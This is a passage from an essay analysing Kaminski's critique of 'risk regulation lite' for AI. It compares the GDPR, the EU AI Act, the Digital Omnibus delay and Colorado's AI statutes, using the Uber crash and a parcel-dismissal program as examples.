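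Wendy Wagner, who studied the regulation of toxic chemicals, used the term "science charade" for presenting policy choices as technical ones. When regulators first had to judge the safety of food additives from animal tests, they converted the results to humans using a factor of one hundred, which they had chosen largely by intuition. The health algorithm's use of cost to stand for need was a similar choice. It may have looked like a modelling decision, but it determined who received scarce care. Supporters of risk regulation say that elected bodies and expert agencies are better placed than a judge in a single case to make trade-offs for a whole society. That is a good argument only if the public can see the trade-offs, and Wagner argues that laypeople, including elected officials, often can't.

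Risk regulation also rarely compensates anyone. Any compensation Herzberg's family received came from a private settlement. The NTSB makes recommendations to companies and agencies. Federal law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages, so her family could not have used the most thorough account of why she died in court.

Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, would fill only part of the gap. Kaminski expects it to fail many victims of AI, especially where the harm is not physical, for the same reasons that make risk regulation attractive. None of the laws the article compares shields companies from lawsuits, so people could in principle have both regulation and the right to sue. But this can change, as it did for medical devices when the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal regulation displaced injured patients' claims under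 state law. Apart from any compensation, a chance to seek redress shows respect for the person harmed, much as the right to contest does.

Regulators can learn about new kinds of injury from lawsuits. Kaminski warns that without this feedback, the rules may stay the same while the technology changes. The Tempe crash fits this argument poorly, because the public learned nothing from the settlement, while the NTSB published a record of the car's last ten seconds before the crash and what Uber changed afterwards. But such inquiries are the exception. The NTSB deals only with transport, and it was academics who found the bias in the health algorithm.

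Regulators can try to replace this feedback by working closely with companies and revising the rules as they go. Kaminski has supported this too, but it carries the same danger of industry capture as the GDPR's collaborative approach. Before the Tempe crash, the federal regulator invited developers of self-driving cars to submit voluntary safety self-assessments, which it did not approve or reject. Uber submitted one in November 2018, more than seven months after Herzberg's death.

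Coglianese and Crum accept that, without continuing oversight, companies may "go through the motions", and they call for audits. Their position is closer to Kaminski's than the contrast between defender and critic suggests. But they leave open whether companies should disclose test results to the public or only to regulators, and their plan gives no particular role to the people a system has harmed.

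### Larger risks and Kaminski's conclusion

Other scholars want regulation to reach beyond individual uses such as hiring or health care. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, consider AI's broader risks and how to regulate it as a technology. This concern strengthens the case for acting early, because compensation is a poor substitute for prevention if the feared harm is large enough. It gives less support to calculating risk by multiplying the size of a harm by its likelihood. Kaminski notes that complex systems are more prone to rare catastrophes whose likelihood nobody can estimate well, and the calculation is only as reliable as that estimate. Licences and bans suit such cases better than a company's own risk assessment, because a regulator can require proof of safety before anyone uses the system.

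Kaminski describes the article as mainly diagnostic and does not advise abandoning risk regulation, partly because the other legal tools also fit AI harms poorly. She recommends using more of the tools risk regulation already offers and adding individual rights and liability. In the abstract of an earlier version, Kaminski (2022) lists conditional licensing, liability and design mandates among the neglected options. Arizona could have licensed Uber's tests on condition that every car carried two operators, and suspended the licence when the company removed the second operator. Herzberg's family would still have needed the right to sue if the licence failed to protect her.

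## The EU AI Act and American laws tested against the critique

Kaminski's call for a wider choice of tools came from a comparison of the GDPR, the European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU AI Act, two American bills that never passed, and voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency.

| Instrument | Main tool | Who checks compliance | Rights for affected people |
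|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (in force since 2018) | Data protection impact assessment, repeated while the system is in use | The company, with inspections and fines by data protection authorities | Explanation, human review and a chance to contest |
| Draft EU AI Act (2021) | Conformity assessment before sale, plus some bans and later monitoring | Outside bodies for product safety, mostly the provider itself for fundamental rights | None |
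| Algorithmic Accountability Act (2022 bill) | Algorithmic impact assessment | The company, with enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | None, though companies must record whether they offer an appeal |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | A continuing cycle of mapping, measuring and managing risks | Nobody outside the company | None |
| Washington SB 5116 (2021 bill, state agencies only) | Algorithmic accountability report, plus some bans | The state's chief information officer, after public comment | A chance to contest |

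### Why Kaminski calls it "lite"

Risk regulation can be much stricter than an impact assessment. The Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958, kept food additives off the American market if research showed they might cause cancer. Regulators can also license a product before anyone uses it, monitor it afterwards and order a recall. Kaminski calls the AI version risk regulation "lite" because it mostly relies on companies to assess and reduce their own risks, and regulators step in later, if at all. Lawsuits add little pressure because people harmed by AI struggle to win them.

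None of the five instruments contains a true licensing system, in which a private company needs a regulator's approval before it uses AI. Washington's bill came close by requiring the chief information officer's approval, but only for state agencies. The instruments also lack conditional licences, such as one that could have made Uber keep two operators in each car. The Algorithmic Accountability Act mentions "guard rails" of this kind but leaves companies to set their own.

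Kaminski also finds few rules for when a system goes wrong, such as a compulsory off switch or a threshold at which the company must shut it down. For example, the parcel company might have to suspend its program whenever more than 3% of its dismissals were wrong. The original program, with 20 wrong out of 400 (5%), would have to stop, while the improved one, with 10 out of 390 (about 2.6%), could keep running. But someone would have to review individual dismissals to find out how many were wrong, so even this system-wide tool would work better if drivers could contest their dismissals.

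The other missing tool is compensation. The GDPR is an exception, because Article 82 lets people claim for damage they suffer from a breach of the regulation, including non-material damage such as distress.

### One label for different tools

Kaminski identifies four models of risk regulation that lawmakers have borrowed from, and she thinks these mixed origins explain some of the arguments about it. One is quantitative assessment, which developed in American federal agencies between the 1960s and 1980s. An agency measures a harm in numbers and typically weighs the cost of regulating it against the benefit. Another model, democratic oversight, relies on publicity. For example, the National Environmental Policy Act requires American agencies to publish the expected effects of a project before it starts, so that the public can respond.

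Another model allocates enforcement by risk. It spread from a British government review, the Hampton Report of 2005. A regulator rates firms or activities as high, medium or low risk and sends most of its inspectors to the riskiest. In enterprise risk management, the company itself looks for problems and fixes them for as long as it uses a product, often to avoid liability or penalties.

An impact assessment can belong to any of these models, but it's hard to design one that serves them all. Suppose an engineer at the parcel company suspects that the program is unfair to rural drivers. Enterprise risk management works best if the engineer writes this down frankly and the company fixes it. If the company has to publish the assessment, its lawyers may prefer that the engineer write nothing. But an assessment that stays inside the company is close to useless to a drivers' union. A regulator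 deciding where to send inspectors needs a risk rating it can compare with other companies', and an economist would want the unfairness expressed in money.

The models also conflict over timing. The company may retrain its program every month, and repeating a public consultation each time would be very expensive. Democratic oversight therefore tends to happen once, before a system starts, while enterprise risk management continues afterward.

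The Algorithmic Accountability Act offered a compromise in which companies could keep their full assessments private, while the FTC would publish an annual report and a database containing parts of them. Kaminski calls this creative but only partial. Full publication also has a weakness, because under the environmental model an American agency can disclose that a project will do serious damage and then build it anyway. Kaminski therefore doesn't present that model as the answer, but she still doubts that companies will reduce risks for the public if nobody outside can check.

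### The AI Act as the Commission drafted it

Kaminski found "lots to like" in the draft AI Act, which used more of the available tools than the other four. It sorted uses of AI into tiers, banning a few, such as some forms of social scoring, and placing detailed duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. For most other uses, it only encouraged voluntary codes of conduct. Providers, the companies that develop or sell AI systems, had to register high-risk systems and keep monitoring them after sale.

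Before selling a high-risk system, a provider had to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system met the Act's requirements. If the system was part of a product that could injure people, an outside organisation called a notified body usually inspected it. For most systems that mainly threatened fundamental rights, the provider reviewed its own documents and certified itself. The firm that sold the parcel company its dismissal program would have judged for itself whether the program was good enough to sell. Kaminski calls self-assessment licensing "ultra-lite", but accepts that it has some value because a regulator can later compare the system's performance with what the provider wrote.

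The draft also left much of the technical detail to private standards bodies. Providers had to test their systems against "preliminarily defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Such metrics can measure how often a system misreads an address, but Kaminski asks how anyone could apply them to dignity or autonomy. NIST had run into the same difficulty. In an early draft of its framework, it separated technical qualities such as accuracy from social ones such as privacy, and acknowledged that developers could not yet measure the social ones automatically. A standards body makes a political decision when it chooses a measure of fairness, and those taking part are usually engineers and companies, with few of the people the system will evaluate.

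Kaminski predicted "cliff effects" at the boundaries between tiers. Two systems that carry nearly the same risk can fall into different tiers, so that one faces the full set of duties and the other almost none. National governments can't easily fill such a gap, because one aim of the Act was to stop member states from passing different rules, including stricter ones. Much would also depend on which authority supervised the systems. Kaminski expected a data protection regulator to be better prepared than one used to approving products such as lifts.

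Kaminski found the lack of any individual rights the strangest omission in a law meant largely to protect human rights. The EU's data protection authorities had made the same criticism in a 2021 joint opinion, calling the absence of the affected individual a "blind spot".

### What the adopted Act added

The EU adopted the Act in 2024 as Regulation 2024/1689, and some of Kaminski's criticisms still apply to it. Providers of hiring, credit and education systems still certify themselves. Private standards also remain important, because the law presumes that a provider who follows the official ones has met the requirements they cover. The adopted text made the high-risk tier less rigid by letting a provider show that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but the provider makes that judgement first. Systems that profile people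 don't qualify for this exemption, so the parcel company's program would remain high-risk.

The Act's text changed most on individual rights. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) noted that the version the European Parliament approved in March 2024 included some rights and remedies that the Commission's proposal lacked. Three articles of the Act bear directly on the "blind spot".

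Article 27 requires some deployers (organisations that use an AI system) to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm those people might suffer and how humans will oversee the system. They must also plan what to do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The assessment answers part of the criticism, because a deployer knows much more than a software developer about the people it will judge.

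However, the duty mainly covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer such as the parcel company isn't covered, although the GDPR still requires it to assess its data processing. Deployers must send the results to a regulator but don't need its approval. Public bodies enter a summary in an EU database, but a bank has no general duty to publish anything. The Act only suggests consulting affected groups. Article 27 is therefore closer to enterprise risk management than to democratic oversight.

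Under Article 85, anyone with reason to believe that somebody has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the kind of regulator that polices product safety. The complainant doesn't have to be the person harmed, so a union could complain on the drivers' behalf. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision or a remedy. The GDPR is stronger because a data protection authority must tell people the outcome of their complaint, and they can go to court if it ignores them.

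Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives individuals a right to an explanation. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 86*, covers decisions that a deployer makes "on the basis of the output" of most kinds of listed high-risk system. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

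This right is broader than the GDPR's in one important way, because the decision doesn't have to be solely automated. If a manager at the parcel company reads the program's recommendation, considers it and dismisses the driver, Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply, but Article 86 does. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it mostly covers decisions that the GDPR doesn't.

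But Article 86 contains no right to human review or to contest the decision. The driver could learn that the main element was a low delivery count and still have no right under the Act to make anyone check the depot's records. The driver could complain under Article 85, but a wrong dismissal isn't necessarily a breach of the Act. Kaminski argued about the GDPR that an explanation is valuable mainly because people can use it to challenge a decision. The AI Act gives the driver an explanation but no right to challenge the dismissal, though national employment law may provide one.

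Article 86 has already attracted much comment, including a chapter by Kaminski and Malgieri (2026), *The Right to Explanation in the AI Act*. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, a European consumer organisation, called the right essential for accountability and redress. *The Right to Explanation* (2025), an article in the *Journal of AI Law and Regulation*, describes the provision as innovative but structurally weak on enforceability and accountability. MediaLaws' *The AI Act’s Right to Explanation* criticises its wording for not adequately addressing AI's role in individual decisions.

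### Delay and the missing liability law

Few people have been able to test any of this because the EU postponed most high-risk duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. It did so in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This law is separate from the GDPR amendments that the EU was still negotiating in late 2026. The rules for listed uses such as hiring and credit now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

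Article 27 is among the postponed duties. It is less clear whether Article 86 is also postponed. It belongs to a different chapter but depends on the postponed rules that define high-risk systems, so people may struggle to use it before December 2027.

According to Danish Standards, the Act's central duties were delayed partly because companies did not yet have the standards they needed. Lawmakers had passed the Act before standards bodies finished their work, which supports Kaminski's worry about leaving the criteria until later.

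Besides the postponement, the Omnibus gave companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias and gave the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Those bans began on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. These changes strengthen system-wide oversight and the use of outright bans, which Kaminski thought lawmakers neglected, but Article 86 still does not include a right to contest.

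The EU has also dropped a proposed law that would have helped people get compensation for harm caused by AI. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to the AI output that caused the harm. These powers would have made it easier to get evidence and prove causation, two obstacles that Kaminski expected to defeat many claims. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

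A revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, fills part of the gap. It treats software as a product and covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. A family like Elaine Herzberg's could use it, but a woman rejected by a hiring program could not, because discrimination alone doesn't count as damage.

### Colorado keeps the rights and drops the assessments

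Colorado's first AI law, SB 24-205, came closer to Kaminski's two-part model than either American bill in the comparison. The governor signed it in May 2024. It created new individual rights and duties to prevent discrimination, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Enacts First Comprehensive U.S. Law Governing Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Its system-wide rules required companies that used high-risk AI to have a risk management policy and to complete an impact assessment every year and after each substantial change, according to SIIA's *Colorado Enacts Expansive AI Consumer Protection Bill, But More Work Is Needed*.

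The law gave individuals fairly strong rights. A company had to tell people before it used such a system to make an important decision about them. If the decision went against them, it had to state the main reasons, let them correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. Only the attorney general could enforce the law.

Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that legislators moved the start from February to June 2026, and that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

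The new statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does not require impact assessments, and nobody has to test a system for bias before using it. Developers must tell the companies that use their systems about known risks, limitations and categories of training data, and both must keep records for three years. Kaminski thought in 2023 that lawmakers were very unlikely to abandon AI risk regulation entirely. Colorado has now dropped much of it but kept a version of the individual rights, which most of the instruments Kaminski compared lacked.

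A parcel driver employed in Colorado would get a notice in advance and, within 30 days of the dismissal, a plain description of the decision and the program's role in it. If the driver asked, the company would also provide the program's name, its developer, and the types and sources of data it used. The statute no longer expressly requires the company to give the principal reasons for the decision, although the attorney general's rules could clarify what the description must contain. A self-employed driver would probably get none of this, because the law covers only work that creates or may create an employment relationship.

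The right to correct data wouldn't help the driver with the late van. The driver did make fewer deliveries, so the number is accurate, and the law doesn't require companies to correct scores or predictions. The driver would need human review, which the statute defines more precisely than the GDPR does. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not simply default to the program's output.

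However, the company has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the statute doesn't define the phrase. In the earlier calculation, hearings for every dismissed driver cost more than they saved. If a review is commercially reasonable only when it saves at least as much as it costs, the company could refuse those hearings, and the cost-benefit test that Kaminski criticised in risk regulation would then limit an individual right. The attorney general has to adopt rules on the right to review by 1 January 2027 and could exclude this reading.

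A company can also withhold trade secrets if it tells the consumer it has done so. Unlike the GDPR as the EU's Court of Justice interprets it, the statute sets up no procedure for an authority or court to review that choice.

As under the 2024 law, only the attorney general can enforce these duties. The statute creates no new right to sue but leaves existing rights in place. People can still bring discrimination claims under state law against both the developer and the company that used the system, and neither can use a contract to pass on liability for its own discrimination. The records that companies must keep might help such claims, but without impact assessments, even the company may not know there is a pattern of discrimination to look for.

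Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, enough for less than half a full-time post. The attorney general has also promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise is not binding. Crenshaw asked for a delay of at least twelve months after the final rules and a quantitative analysis of their cost to businesses.
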